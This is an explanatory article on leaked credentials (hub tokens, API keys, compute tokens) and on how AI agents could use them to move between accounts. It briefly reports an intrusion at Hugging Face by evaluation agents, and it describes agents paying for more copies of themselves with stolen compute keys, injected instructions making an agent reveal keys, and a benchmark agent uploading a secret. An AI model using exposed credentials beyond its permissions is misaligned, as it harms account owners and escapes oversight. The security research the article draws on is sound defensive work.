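# Exposed credentials on model hubs and serverless compute, and how AI agents use them to reach other accounts

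## Credentials, model hubs and serverless compute

A credential is any secret that proves a right of access, such as a password, a token, a key or a certificate. People who build machine-learning systems handle many of them because they often download models from one company's site, rent graphics processors (GPUs) from another and keep their data with a third. Their programs have to log in to each service without a person at the keyboard, so someone pastes in the credentials beforehand, and some of those credentials end up where strangers can read them. AI agents are language models that act over many steps through tools such as a command line or a browser. They have used exposed credentials, including in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's evaluation agents.

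### How an access token works

A person logs in to a website with a password and often a second proof, such as a code from a phone. A program that makes thousands of requests a day can't wait for someone to do this each time, so the account's owner has the service issue an access token, a string that gives whoever presents it the rights attached to it, with no further check of identity. The program sends the token with each request, and the server checks that the token is valid and permits the request before responding. An API key is an access token for calling a service from a program, and the service usually bills the account that owns the key.

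Most of these strings are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, defines a bearer token as one that "any party in possession of the token" can use in any way that any other holder can. The holder does not have to prove anything else, such as control of a cryptographic key, so a copy works as well as the original. GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code, requires a username alongside the token on the command line but uses only the token to establish who is calling, according to *Managing your personal access tokens*.

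A stolen token also lets its holder bypass the second authentication factor, because a program that presents a token doesn't go through the login page. MITRE's *Use Alternate Authentication Material*, an entry in the non-profit's catalogue of attack techniques, adds that changing the password may not help, and that even the service provider can find the abuse hard to detect because the requests may look like the owner's normal activity.

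Under the standard, a server should refuse an expired or revoked token, and should also refuse a valid token when the request goes beyond what it permits. Once a stranger has a copy of a token, the main limits on the damage are what the token permits and how long it keeps working.

### Scope, ownership and lifetime

A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three kinds of token. A read token gives access to every repository (a project folder with its history) that its owner can read, including the private ones of any organisation the owner belongs to. A write token also allows changes to whatever the owner can change. A fine-grained token covers only the resources its creator picks, such as a single model. A fine-grained token can still be broad, because the ready-made settings listed in Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained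 Token Presets* (2026) range from Read-Only to Full Access. Giving each credential only the scope its task needs is called least privilege.

A GitHub token can do whatever its owner can do, except what its scope excludes. An administrator's token can therefore reach far more than an intern's with identical settings. GitHub's older "classic" tokens reach every repository their owner can reach, while its fine-grained tokens are limited to the resources of one user or organisation. Fine-grained tokens cannot yet do some things, such as work across several organisations at once, which gives people a practical reason to keep classic tokens.

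A service account is an account for a machine rather than a person. Weights & Biases (W&B) runs an experiment tracker, a service that records how each training run went, and its *Service accounts* lists automated training jobs and shared notebooks among the uses of such accounts. According to W&B's *Manage API keys*, the key of a team's service account gives access to one team, and the key of an organisation's service account gives access to all its teams. A personal key gives access to every organisation its user belongs to, so the key a researcher creates for convenience can have the widest access of the three. Similarly, *Service Users*, from the compute company Modal, explains that service accounts start with no access, whereas human members start with the right to contribute everywhere in the shared account.

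Service accounts have narrower access, but their credentials tend to be long-lived. A Modal service account's credentials never expire unless the creator sets an expiry time. GitHub also allows tokens with no end date, although it removes any that have gone unused for a year. A short-lived credential serves one job and expires by itself within minutes or hours. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers set temporary credentials to last anywhere from a few minutes to several hours. Hugging Face lets an automated job present an identity document from the system that runs it and receive a new hub token at the start of each run, so nobody has to store a token between runs.

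Revocation means making a credential stop working. It can be partial. When an organisation's administrator at Hugging Face revokes a member's token, the token can no longer access that organisation's resources but still works everywhere else. Rotation means replacing a credential with a new one and revoking the old one. W&B tells customers to create the new key, update every script and job that uses the old one, and confirm that everything runs before deleting the old key. Both keys work until then. If the old key is already public, W&B advises deleting it at once and accepting that jobs will break, because an exposed key stays valid until someone deletes it.

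### What a model hub stores

A model hub is a site where people store and share models, datasets and demonstration applications. Hugging Face runs the best-known one. Its *Hub documentation* lists more than 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 2 million hosted applications, called Spaces. Most of these are stored in Git repositories, which keep earlier versions of each file along with the current one. This history is useful for research, but it also means that if someone uploads a file containing a key and later deletes the file, the key normally remains in the history.

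The hub also has storage without version history, meant for training logs and half-finished models. It stores container images too, which package an application with everything it needs to run. A company or laboratory can group accounts under an organisation to manage its work in one place.

A Space is a running program as well as a set of files. Its code is stored in a repository like any other and often calls an outside service that requires a key. Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview* tells developers to keep such keys out of the code and enter them in the application's settings. The hub therefore holds working keys to other companies' services alongside published work, and it usually passes them to the running program as environment variables, which are named values a program can look up while it runs. The settings have two easily confused categories. According to a reply to the user pradhann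 on Hugging Face's forum, "variables" are public and anyone who duplicates the application can reuse them, while "secrets" stay private.

### How serverless compute turns a key into machines and a bill

Serverless compute is rented computing in which the provider starts and stops machines on demand and the customer supplies only code and a key. Modal's *Introduction* says that the customer opens an account, installs a small software package and authenticates once. Modal then puts the customer's code in a container (an isolated package that can run on any suitable machine), runs it in the cloud, adds containers when demand rises, and charges by the second. A valid token connects code to a paying account, so code that arrives with the token runs at that account's expense and within the permissions of the token's owner.

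Modal's *Pricing as magical as our product* lists the Nvidia H100, a GPU that many laboratories use for training, at $0.001192 a second, or about $4.29 an hour. The entry-level plan allows ten GPUs at once. Running ten H100s continuously costs about $43 an hour, or $1,030 a day, before CPU and memory charges. The next plan allows fifty, which would cost roughly $5,150 a day.

Modal's *Budgets* describes a monthly cap on the whole account and a separate limit on out-of-pocket spending, at which the company stops jobs that would add to the charge. A monthly cap does little to limit how quickly the money is spent, and fifty H100s would use up a $1,000 budget in under five hours. Modal's *Billing* explains that the company charges the customer's card during the month when usage passes certain thresholds, and that each successful charge raises the highest cap the customer may set. Long-standing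 customers can therefore set higher caps than new ones, and a leaked token from an account with a high cap can cost the account's owner more.

### The keys that one fine-tuning project gathers

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Suppose a researcher at a small company wants to fine-tune a model to answer customers' questions in the company's style. The base model is on a hub, and its publisher approves users individually, so the researcher needs a hub token to download it. The researcher creates a write token, which will also work for uploading the finished model. The customer questions are in cloud storage, which requires a key, and training needs GPUs, which require a token for a compute platform. The researcher also uses an API key to get extra training examples from a commercial model provider. The training code is on a code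 host, and an experiment tracker records the results. Finally, the researcher publishes a demonstration on the hub that compares the new model with the commercial one.

The training runs on rented machines, so developers have to copy most of the keys there. Modal's *Secrets* describes a store for these keys, with templates for services including Hugging Face and Weights & Biases, and a way to import keys from a file on the developer's computer. *Manage secrets securely*, from the serverless provider fal, notes that most AI applications need credentials for outside services. AMD's *Secrets*, which covers the company's workbench for AI projects, lists hub tokens, container registry logins, cloud storage keys and database credentials.

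For the imaginary researcher, the result looks like this:

| Service | What the credential permits | Where copies come to rest |
|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Downloading the base model, uploading the new one, changing the owner's other repositories | Laptop, notebook, compute platform's secret store |
| Cloud storage | Reading and writing the training data | Laptop, compute platform's secret store |
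| Compute platform | Running code at the account's expense | Laptop, code host's settings for automated runs |
| Model provider | Calling a commercial model, with a charge for each call | Laptop, compute platform's secret store, hosted demonstration's settings |
| Code host | Fetching and changing private code | Laptop, compute platform's secret store |
| Experiment tracker | Reading and writing training records | Laptop, notebook, compute platform's secret store |

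That makes six credentials and fifteen copies for one person's project. The two notebook copies are bad practice, since W&B and others tell customers not to write keys into code, but the project needs the other thirteen. W&B and Modal take the sensible precaution of showing a new secret in full only once, but this creates another copy because the researcher has to save the secret somewhere immediately. The number grows again when a colleague takes over the notebook or someone sets up a second training job.

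Credential sprawl is the spread of many credentials, and many copies of each, over places that nobody tracks as a whole. Each service can track its own keys fairly well. W&B shows who owns a key and when it was last used, and Hugging Face lets some organisations list tokens to find those that are too broad, stale or idle. But neither company can see whether a key has also been copied to a notebook on a laptop or to another company's secret store. OpenAI's *Access tokens* advises customers to limit token creation to people who know where each token is stored, which automated jobs depend on it and how it will be replaced. Under sprawl, nobody knows all of this for every copy. Rotation is the first task to become difficult, because updating every job that uses a key requires knowing which jobs those are.

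### Lateral movement and AI agents

Lateral movement means using access to one account or system to gain access to others. MITRE describes intruders who move through several systems and accounts to reach their target, and notes that using legitimate credentials can be stealthier than bringing their own tools. Textbook cases happen within a single company's network, but in machine-learning work the steps can cross from one company to another. In the example above, the compute platform's secret store holds five of the six credentials, so whoever controls that account may be able to reach five other accounts, as far as the credentials' scopes allow.

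People already give AI agents credentials for legitimate reasons. Anthropic's *Compute providers* describes how Claude, the company's model, can propose a paid GPU job on a user's connected Modal account. The user approves each job individually or gives approval for a whole conversation. An agent that can do this can read documentation, write code and interpret error messages, and those skills are equally useful for working out what an exposed key gives access to.

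The most obvious difference between an agent and a human intruder is speed. A person who finds an unfamiliar key has to work out which service issued it, read its manual and write some code, while an agent can do all of this in one run. Simple scripts, which human intruders have long used, are faster still, but they handle only the cases their authors foresaw, whereas an agent can read the notes around a key and adapt. The owner may therefore have less time to revoke the key before someone uses it.

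Patience matters when searching for scattered credentials because many will have expired or will give access to nothing of interest. A person gets bored or decides to spend the time on something else, whereas an agent can continue until it reaches a limit on its run or budget.

One operator can start many instances of the same agent and give each a different lead, whereas a human group would have to recruit more people. The infrastructure for this is commercially available. Modal, for example, advertises "thousands" of isolated environments for running AI-written code. The number of copies is limited because each one costs money and services restrict how many requests an account may make. But an agent can use a compute token or a model provider's key to pay for more copies, so these credentials are worth more to it than the data behind them would suggest.

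## Access tokens exposed on model hubs

### The 2023 count

In November 2023, Bar Lanyado and colleagues at the security company Lasso made the first large count of exposed hub tokens. They searched Hugging Face and GitHub for text formatted like a Hugging Face token, then checked each match against Hugging Face's servers to see whether it still worked. For a working token, the servers also returned its owner, its permissions and the organisations the owner belonged to.

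In *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, Lanyado (2023) reported 1,681 valid tokens that together gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Google and VMware. Of these tokens, 655 (about 39%) had write permission, including 77 (fewer than 5% of all tokens) that could write to an organisation's repositories. The other write tokens presumably covered only their owners' personal repositories.

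Several news reports misreported these figures. TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* attributed all 655 write tokens to organisations, more than eight times the actual number. The Register wrote that 77 organisations were open to changes, but Lanyado counted 77 tokens, and two members of the same organisation may each have leaked one.

The number of organisations is much larger than 77 because it includes those whose repositories a token could read but not change. Lasso's researchers could access more than 10,000 private models and 2,500 associated datasets. A read token can be enough for an attacker to copy an unreleased model that a company keeps on the hub.

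The true number of working public tokens was probably higher, because the researchers relied on the two sites' own search functions, which miss some stored content, such as old versions of files.

### What write access allows

A stranger with write access can replace the files in an existing repository. Programs that load a model by name normally fetch its current version unless the developer has specified an earlier one, so a replaced file can reach users the next time they download the model. Lasso's researchers had write access to the organisations behind three well-known families of language models: Meta's Llama 2, Pythia from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, and Bloom from BigScience, an international research project. They demonstrated this access by creating a model repository called "test" inside Meta's organisation.

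How much harm a replaced model can do depends partly on its file format. Some older formats for storing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can also contain code that runs when someone loads the file, which would let an attacker run commands on the user's machine. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, told The Register that a newer format prevents this. EleutherAI had helped develop it with Hugging Face and Stability AI, and it was already the norm on the hub. Biderman said that the format had "massively reduced" the possible harm, but that leaked keys still did real harm to users and organisations. Someone with write access can still use the newer format to upload weights that make the model give worse or deliberately misleading answers.

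The tokens also gave write access to 14 datasets that were downloaded tens or hundreds of thousands of times a month. Someone who alters a dataset can influence what models learn from it, an attack known as training data poisoning. Poisoning can be harder to undo than the replacement of a model, because restoring the dataset's old files from the repository's history doesn't change models already trained on the altered data.

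### A retired token type that still worked

Hugging Face used to issue tokens that belonged to an organisation instead of a person. By November 2023 the company had announced that these were deprecated, and its Python library blocked logins that used them. The library runs on the user's own computer, so the user can change this check. Lanyado found that the servers no longer accepted the tokens for writing but still accepted them for reading. Lasso's researchers used an exposed organisation token to download a private Microsoft model.

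Existing tokens of a deprecated type remain usable until the server rejects them for every kind of request. A type that the server rejects for only some requests may be riskier than a current one, because owners who believe their old tokens no longer work have no reason to look for exposed copies.

Hugging Face stopped accepting the tokens for reading after Lasso reported the problem. In 2024, after secrets leaked from its hosted applications, the company said it had removed organisation tokens completely, according to SecurityWeek. It also planned to deprecate the "classic" read and write tokens "in the near future", once fine-grained tokens could do everything they did. However, its documentation still lists these broad tokens as authorised by default, although administrators on its Team and Enterprise plans can require fine-grained tokens for access to their organisation.

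### How the companies responded

Lasso informed the users and organisations it had identified. The same day, Meta, Google, Microsoft, VMware and many others revoked their tokens and removed the public code that contained them. Hugging Face told TechTarget that it had invalidated every token the researchers found. These responses don't show how long the tokens had been public or whether anyone else had used them.

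Hugging Face and Lasso disagreed about who was responsible. Hugging Face said that the tokens were exposed "due to users posting their tokens" on the hub, GitHub and other platforms. Lasso's Lanyado argued that Hugging Face and similar platforms were not actively protecting users whose tokens had leaked. He recommended that the company constantly scan for exposed tokens and either revoke them or notify their owners. GitHub already revoked its own tokens when they appeared in public repositories. Lanyado's recommendation was sound even though users made the original mistake, because the issuer of a token can revoke it without waiting for its owner to act. Hugging Face promised business customers finer control over permissions and said that it was working with GitHub to keep valid tokens out of public code.

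### What later researchers have counted

No one appears to have published a repeat of the 2023 count. Later researchers have searched different places and counted different things, so it isn't possible to say whether the number of exposed hub tokens has risen or fallen since 2023.

The closest later figure comes from Truffle Security, which makes TruffleHog, a tool that scans for exposed secrets. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* describes a scan of the hub's public datasets that began before news of the July 2026 intrusion broke. The scan found 787 live Hugging Face tokens, of which 237 had write access and 70 had administrator rights over an organisation. The true total in public datasets may be higher, because the scan finished without errors on only about 670,000 of roughly 815,000 dataset repositories.

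About 700 of the 787 tokens had first leaked elsewhere, in public text that other people collected and republished as training data. Another 63 were working tokens that owners had put in their own datasets. These were usually the tokens they used for uploading, left in a notebook, a cache file or a backup. In one case, an administrator of several organisations that publish training data exposed a write token in a dataset belonging to one of them.

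The tokens were still live partly because automatic revocation is limited. According to Ayrey, Hugging Face scans every upload to a public repository and emails the author about any verified secret, but it immediately revokes its own tokens only for organisations on its Enterprise plan. Immediate revocation therefore doesn't cover individuals, organisations on other plans, or owners whose tokens reached the hub in someone else's text dataset.

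Tokens also leak through hosted applications. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) examined 972,546 public applications collected from Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope between September 2024 and December 2025. It found 3,418 different credentials written directly into the code or container images of 4,846 applications. Most of the exposure was in the source code of Hugging Face Spaces, where 3,209 applications (about one in 300) contained 2,934 different credentials that Hugging Face's own scanning had missed.

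Only 125 of the credentials were Hugging Face tokens. The others included private cryptographic keys, cloud keys and tokens for GitHub, OpenAI and Telegram. This sample suggests that someone who searches hosted applications will find far more credentials for other services than for the hub itself. The count of 125 is not directly comparable with the figures from Lasso and Truffle Security, because Gu and colleagues counted strings that a scanner had identified as credentials, while the two companies checked that each token worked.

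An exposed token can spread through copying. Gu and colleagues found a Hugging Face token from the Replicate team's own account in the container image of an official Replicate application. The same token was also in the images of 76 other applications, whose developers could not have found it by checking only their own code.

Developers who follow the official advice to enter their keys in a Space's settings can still leak them if the program prints them to its log. Gu and colleagues found that other users could read the logs of public Spaces. Their software flagged 936 applications that seemed to print secrets, and a manual check of 500 of them confirmed 94 leaks, which suggests around 180 in total. Hugging Face hides its own tokens in these logs, but not the keys of other services.

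*Exposure Report*, by the cloud security company Wiz, examined the private companies on Forbes magazine's list of 50 leading AI companies, leaving out the few with no presence on GitHub. It found that 65% had leaked at least one working credential on GitHub. The figure covers credentials of every kind, so at most 65% leaked a hub token. At one unnamed company, a single Hugging Face token in a deleted copy of a repository gave access to about 1,000 private models. Employees of the same company had also leaked keys to their experiment tracker, which exposed the training data for many private models.

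Wiz searched more deeply than Lasso, checking old versions, deleted copies and employees' personal projects. This helps explain how one company with no public repositories could still have a leak. Another company had 60 public repositories and no leak that Wiz could find. Across code hosts more generally, GitGuardian's *Hugging Face user access token* gives a rate of 114 tokens per million commits (saved changes to code).

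Companies responded less well to these later disclosures than they had in 2023. Almost half of Wiz's reports failed to reach the company or got no reply, and many companies had no official channel for them. Tenable (2025), another security company, found a Hugging Face token with privileged permissions in the code of an open-source project. The token put several organisations' accounts on the hub at risk. Tenable asked for a security contact in April and again in May, and eventually published a warning with no fix available. It advised people to treat any model from those organisations as untrusted.

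### Why a few accounts matter most

A count of exposed tokens gives a token for a student's abandoned test project the same weight as one for a model that thousands of companies use. Downloads on the hub are very unevenly distributed, so the damage a write token could do varies enormously.

The 50 most downloaded publishers on Hugging Face accounted for 36.45 billion of the hub's 45.44 billion model downloads, or 80.22%, with only 3.41% of its models. These figures come from a community article, *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2025), which used data from October 1, 2025. Downloads are also concentrated in a small number of models. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reported that the 200 most popular models received 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads each.

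These figures count downloads rather than people, and automated systems may download the same model repeatedly. Hugging Face acknowledges that this inflates the numbers for small models. Automated downloads still matter when estimating the damage from a stolen token, because a program that fetches a model every night would also fetch a tampered version, probably without anyone looking at it.

Most exposed write tokens probably give access to repositories that hardly anyone uses. The danger comes from the few that belong to people with access to a popular account. The 2023 leak included some of these, which gave Lasso's researchers write access to the accounts of Meta and BigScience. Both were among the fifty publishers in 2025.

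Even then, a token may not cover everything a publisher owns. The article groups related accounts into entities, and Meta's entity has three. Llama models made up 9% of Meta's downloads, while RoBERTa, an older family of language models that Meta keeps in a different account, made up 48.3%. A token limited to the Llama organisation could not have changed the RoBERTa models. Splitting popular models between accounts therefore limits the damage from one leaked token, provided the employee's token doesn't have write access to all of them.

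Sixteen of the fifty were individuals, and they received 12.1% of the group's downloads, or roughly a tenth of all downloads on the hub. Only six of the sixteen published a new model in 2025. The others may still have working tokens in old notebooks and scripts, and someone who has moved on to other work could easily miss an email about a leak or a change to an old model. Personal accounts also lack the automatic revocation that Enterprise organisations get. Hugging Face could reduce the risk considerably by extending that protection to every account with widely downloaded models, including those without a paid business plan.

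## Secrets in notebooks, code repositories and datasets

Most of the working Hugging Face tokens that Ayrey found in the hub's public datasets had first leaked elsewhere. Credentials leak through notebooks, code repositories, container images and web pages, and a key can remain in any of these after its owner believes it is gone. AI agents have added new places where credentials can leak, because their tools need keys and because agents now write and upload code themselves.

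### Notebooks

A notebook is a document for writing code in short blocks, called cells, and running them one at a time. The software shows each cell's results below it and saves them in the same file as the code. A developer who follows the official advice and loads a key from outside the notebook may then print the settings to check that they loaded, which saves the key in the file. Wiz's *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI* shows cases in which typing a variable's name or running a diagnostic function also saved secrets in the notebook.

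Clearing the results before sharing a notebook removes those copies, but a key typed into a cell stays in the code. GitGuardian's *How to Handle Secrets in Jupyter Notebooks* adds that automatic saves can put further copies in temporary files. Git's exclusion rules don't help much because they can keep a whole notebook out of a repository, but not just its results.

The largest count comes from NVIDIA's AI security team, which used TruffleHog to scan about 3.5 million Python files and notebooks from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. People had run these files between April 2020 and August 2023. Counting only credentials that still worked, the team found more than 140 different ones for services such as OpenAI, AWS and GitHub, or roughly one for every 25,000 files.

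The rate per project must be higher, because many of the files were versions of the same notebook. Kaggle also usually supplies the data for its competitions, so competitors may need fewer keys than researchers elsewhere. No comparable academic count of notebooks seems to exist.

Wiz's findings on notebooks were much worse. In a month of scanning thousands of public code repositories, it found hundreds of working secrets, more of them in notebooks than in any other type of file. Hugging Face tokens were the most common kind in notebooks, followed by keys for OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud and keys for Weights & Biases. Wiz picked repositories for their development activity and says the study was not systematic. The two results are compatible because notebooks as a group can account for many of the keys that machine-learning developers leak even if a typical notebook is harmless.

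### Code repositories

A key deleted from a code repository stays in the Git history, just as it does on a model hub. It may also remain in forks, which are copies of the repository made by other people, because cleaning up the original doesn't change them. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found more than 50 forks that still contained keys the original owners had removed.

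Most of the figures on leaks in code come from GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning and monitors public commits on GitHub. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in public commits during 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The number of commits grew by about 43%, to 1.94 billion. Developers were therefore no more careless than in 2024 as measured by secrets per commit, which fell by around 6%.

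The number of leaked keys for AI services grew much faster than the total. GitGuardian counted 1,275,105, up 81%, including 113,000 for the Chinese model provider DeepSeek. GitHub blocks many keys it recognises before they become public, but it takes time to add protection for each new provider. Some of the increase may come from better recognition. GitGuardian added 105 detectors during the year, many for AI services, and now assigns to named providers some keys it would previously have classed as generic. Leaked keys for Weights & Biases rose by 114%, while the number for Hugging Face was stable.

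GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, against 5.6% of public ones, and attributes the difference to developers taking less care when they think no outsider will look. That explanation is plausible but may be incomplete, because internal repositories usually belong to companies with databases and cloud accounts to connect to, whereas many public ones are exercises or small tools that need no credentials. GitGuardian also doesn't describe how it chose the internal repositories, so the sixfold gap may not hold for companies in general. A year earlier, GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025) also reported a large gap, with secrets in 35% of private repositories and 4.6% of public ones.

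Even a thorough search of a company's code would miss many of its exposed keys. GitGuardian reports that 28% of the incidents it recorded in 2025 happened entirely in chat, ticketing and documentation tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, where people paste keys while trying to fix something urgent. It rated 56.7% of these incidents as critical, compared with 43.7% of those found only in code.

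### Container images

A container image consists of layers, each recording the changes one build step made to the files. If one step copies in a key and a later step deletes it, a program running in the container can't read the key, but the earlier layer still contains it. Anyone who downloads the image also downloads that layer.

In the main academic measurement, *Secrets Revealed in Container Images*, Dahlmanns, Sander and colleagues (2023) analysed 337,171 container images from Docker Hub, the largest public site for such images, and from private registries left open to the internet. After filtering, they found secrets in 28,621 images, or 8.5%. These contained 52,107 different private cryptographic keys and 3,158 API keys and similar secrets, including 1,213 for AWS.

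For ethical reasons the researchers did not try the API keys, so nobody knows how many worked. They checked the private keys without logging in to anything, by searching the internet for machines that identified themselves with the same keys, and found 275,269 machines using 740 of the leaked keys. Commands in the build process had created many of the private keys, so everyone who runs the same image may share a key that should be unique.

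For cloud services alone, the search patterns matched more than 6.2 million times, but the matches contained only about 74,000 different strings. After the researchers removed examples, test data and random text, 2,920 strings looked genuine, so the raw number of matches would have overstated the problem more than two-thousandfold. The most frequent match was a sample AWS key from a library's documentation, which appeared 291,949 times.

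Most leaked keys belong to the person who published the image. Developers also often build a new image on top of someone else's and inherit any key inside it, as happened with the Replicate team's token. Dahlmanns and colleagues traced only 95 private keys and 19 API secrets to inheritance, and concluded that it was not a major cause of leaks.

GitGuardian more recently found secrets in 18% of the images it scanned in private registries that their owners had unintentionally exposed. Dahlmanns and colleagues found secrets in 6.3% of images from private registries, but the two studies used different detectors and samples, so the figures don't establish an increase. In GitGuardian's images, 60% of cloud keys worked, compared with 47% of those in exposed code on GitLab, a code host that companies can run on their own servers. The difference is probably because images are closer than code to what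 a company runs.

### Web pages and training data

Developers train language models partly on web crawls, which are bulk copies of public pages. A crawler copies whatever a page contains, including keys that a developer has mistakenly put in the code a website sends to visitors' browsers. The archived copy still contains the key after the site's owner removes it from the live page.

Joe Leon, a researcher at Truffle Security, scanned the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a free web archive widely used to train AI models. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports that the scan covered 2.67 billion pages and found 11,908 different secrets, each of which the scanning tool TruffleHog had successfully used to log in. The secrets appeared on 2.76 million pages, about one in a thousand.

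The title is stronger than the evidence supports. Leon scanned a public archive and had no access to any company's private training data. Developers also commonly filter a crawl before they use it. The secrets had little to do with machine learning. Mailchimp, an email marketing service, accounted for the most, with nearly 1,500 different keys. The key that appeared most often, 57,029 times, would be of little use to an intruder because it was for a service that rates how walkable a neighbourhood is.

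Leon's main concern was what models learn from such pages. A model trained on millions of examples of code with hardcoded keys may produce similar code. Even placeholder keys in tutorials contribute to this, because a model can't distinguish live keys from fake ones during training. Leon acknowledges that other training data and later fine-tuning also affect what a model writes, and the scan did not test whether removing such pages would improve a model's code.

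### Configuration files and skills for AI agents

An agent that books meetings, searches the web and queries a database needs access to all three services. Many agents connect to such services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced in November 2024. Developers list each connection in a configuration file, which often includes the keys. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025.

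Developers often write credentials into their files because the instructions tell them to. GitGuardian and Wiz both found setup guides for popular tools that show users how to write a key directly into the file. Wiz says the problem extends to GitHub's official server for MCP, the technology that links agents to outside services. This technology leaves developers with few alternatives. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, which lets a user grant access without handing over a permanent key.

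This habit can spread quickly when an agent becomes popular. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant formerly called Moltbot, became the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history in January 2026. Within days, GitGuardian had found more than 180 secrets in files that OpenClaw users had made public. One secret gave access to all of a healthcare company's internal documentation, and another gave full control of a financial start-up's computing cluster.

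Agents also leak keys through skills, which are packages of instructions and code that teach an agent a new task. Chen and colleagues drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from a marketplace of 170,226, ran the suspicious ones with fake credentials, and confirmed problems in 520 (3.1%). Of these, 83 were malicious and the rest were carelessly written. Only 107 skills had a real credential written into their published files.

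The most common fault, found in 352 skills, was printing credentials while running. When a person runs a program, this might only show a key on their own screen, but when an agent runs it, the printed key enters the model's context. Hostile instructions on a web page that the agent reads later could then cause it to reveal the key. The key at risk is the user's own, and it has not necessarily become public.

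*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined all 48,682 skills in ClawHub, another marketplace, and found the same fault far less often. Software flagged 433 skills with signs of a credential near a print command, and a manual check confirmed 22. A sample of the weaker matches suggested about 125 more, which would bring the total to 0.3% of skills, compared with 2.1% in the study by Chen and colleagues. The two studies covered different marketplaces and used different methods. Li and colleagues read the code, whereas Chen and colleagues ran it and could catch secrets that appear only when a program runs. Nobody has yet applied both methods to the same skills.

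### Code written with AI

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, includes a case in which an agent leaked a key on its own. The testers put fake credentials in a healthcare machine-learning project, then asked an agent to finish the project and upload it to GitLab. The agent noticed some AWS credentials and dismissed them as "not relevant". It later read a file with a Weights & Biases key written into it, treated the key as a normal part of the program, and uploaded the file. This was a single run, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents leak secrets this way.

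GitGuardian's figures are the most widely available evidence on how often credentials leak. For 2025, it reports a leak rate of 3.2% for commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and 1.5% for all public commits. It describes these rates as the share of commits that exposed a credential, but dividing 28.65 million secrets by 1.94 billion commits also gives 1.5%, so a commit with ten keys was probably counted ten times.

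GitGuardian's annual rate for Claude Code is also higher than any of its monthly rates, which peak in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits (3.1%). An average can't exceed the highest month, so the two sets of figures must follow different counting rules. By December the monthly rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as for human developers. Roughly a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits were made in that month, so the annual average is a poor guide to the tool as people used it in late 2025.

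Commit size explains much of the earlier difference. From April onwards, Claude Code commits contained about twice as many lines as human ones on average. At the August peak they leaked about 2.4 times as many secrets, which would be about 20% more per line. The kind of code may matter too. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) examined the 1,000 leading GitHub repositories and found that developers used AI mostly for tests, documentation, routine code and the "glue" that connects components. Code that connects to an outside service is a likely place for a key, whether a person or an AI writes it.

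GitGuardian identified these commits by a line that names Claude as co-author. If a developer removed that line, the commit could be counted as human work. The people using the tool also changed during the year, as monthly commits rose from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December. GitGuardian links the falling leak rate to the release of a new Claude model in late September, but new, more experienced users could also have lowered it. GitGuardian warns against treating the gap as a "simple tool failure", since a person still decides what to publish.

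In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found, by contrast, that AI-generated code contained fewer hard-coded secrets than human code. They identified AI-generated code from comments in which developers said that AI had written it. They compared each piece with human code of similar length, in the same language and from the same repository, written before the project's first known use of AI.

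This is a better comparison because it holds the project and the amount of code roughly constant, but it covers a different kind of AI use. Most of the code came from general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and the AI commits were smaller than human ones, which was not the case in GitGuardian's data. Developers who label AI code may also check it more carefully than those who don't. Neither study can show what today's agents do when they write and upload whole projects with little supervision.

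Chen and colleagues report that 72% of the skills with hard-coded credentials showed signs of AI-assisted development, and they suggest that coding assistants spread the practice. This is weak evidence without the corresponding figure for skills that had no hard-coded credentials. That figure might be just as high, since people who publish skills for AI agents presumably use AI for most of their programming.

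Even if an agent leaks no more secrets per line than a person, it can increase the total number of leaks because it lets people produce much more code and connect it to more services. GitGuardian's totals fit this explanation better than the idea that agents write especially careless code.

### How much the counts can tell

Counts of exposed secrets can differ widely depending on whether they include duplicates and secrets that no longer work. In late 2025, malicious software called Shai-Hulud 2 collected secrets from thousands of developers' computers and automated build machines. GitGuardian analysed the data from 6,943 of these machines and found 294,842 occurrences of 33,185 distinct secrets. At least 3,760 of the distinct secrets still worked, and each working secret was stored in about eight places on the same machine.

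The confirmed share is low in other collections as well:

| Source | Where the candidates came from | Candidates | Confirmed | Type of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian | MCP configuration files | 24,008 | 2,117 (8.8%) | Tried with the service |
| GitGuardian | Exposed GitLab servers | 57,000 | 12% | Tried where possible |
| GitGuardian | Exposed container registries | 23,000 | 15% | Tried where possible |
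| GitGuardian | Machines hit by Shai-Hulud 2 | 33,185 | At least 3,760 (11%) | Validity at time of analysis |
| Li and colleagues | Skills flagged for printing credentials | 433 | 22 (5.1%) | Manual review of the code |

Some of the rest are placeholders or revoked keys, but others are working passwords that an outsider can't test, such as one for a database inside a company's network. GitGuardian has 1.3 million secrets that it cannot validate, and it rates 17,000 of them as critical. It also estimates that about 10% of working secrets are low-risk, for instance because they open only a test environment.

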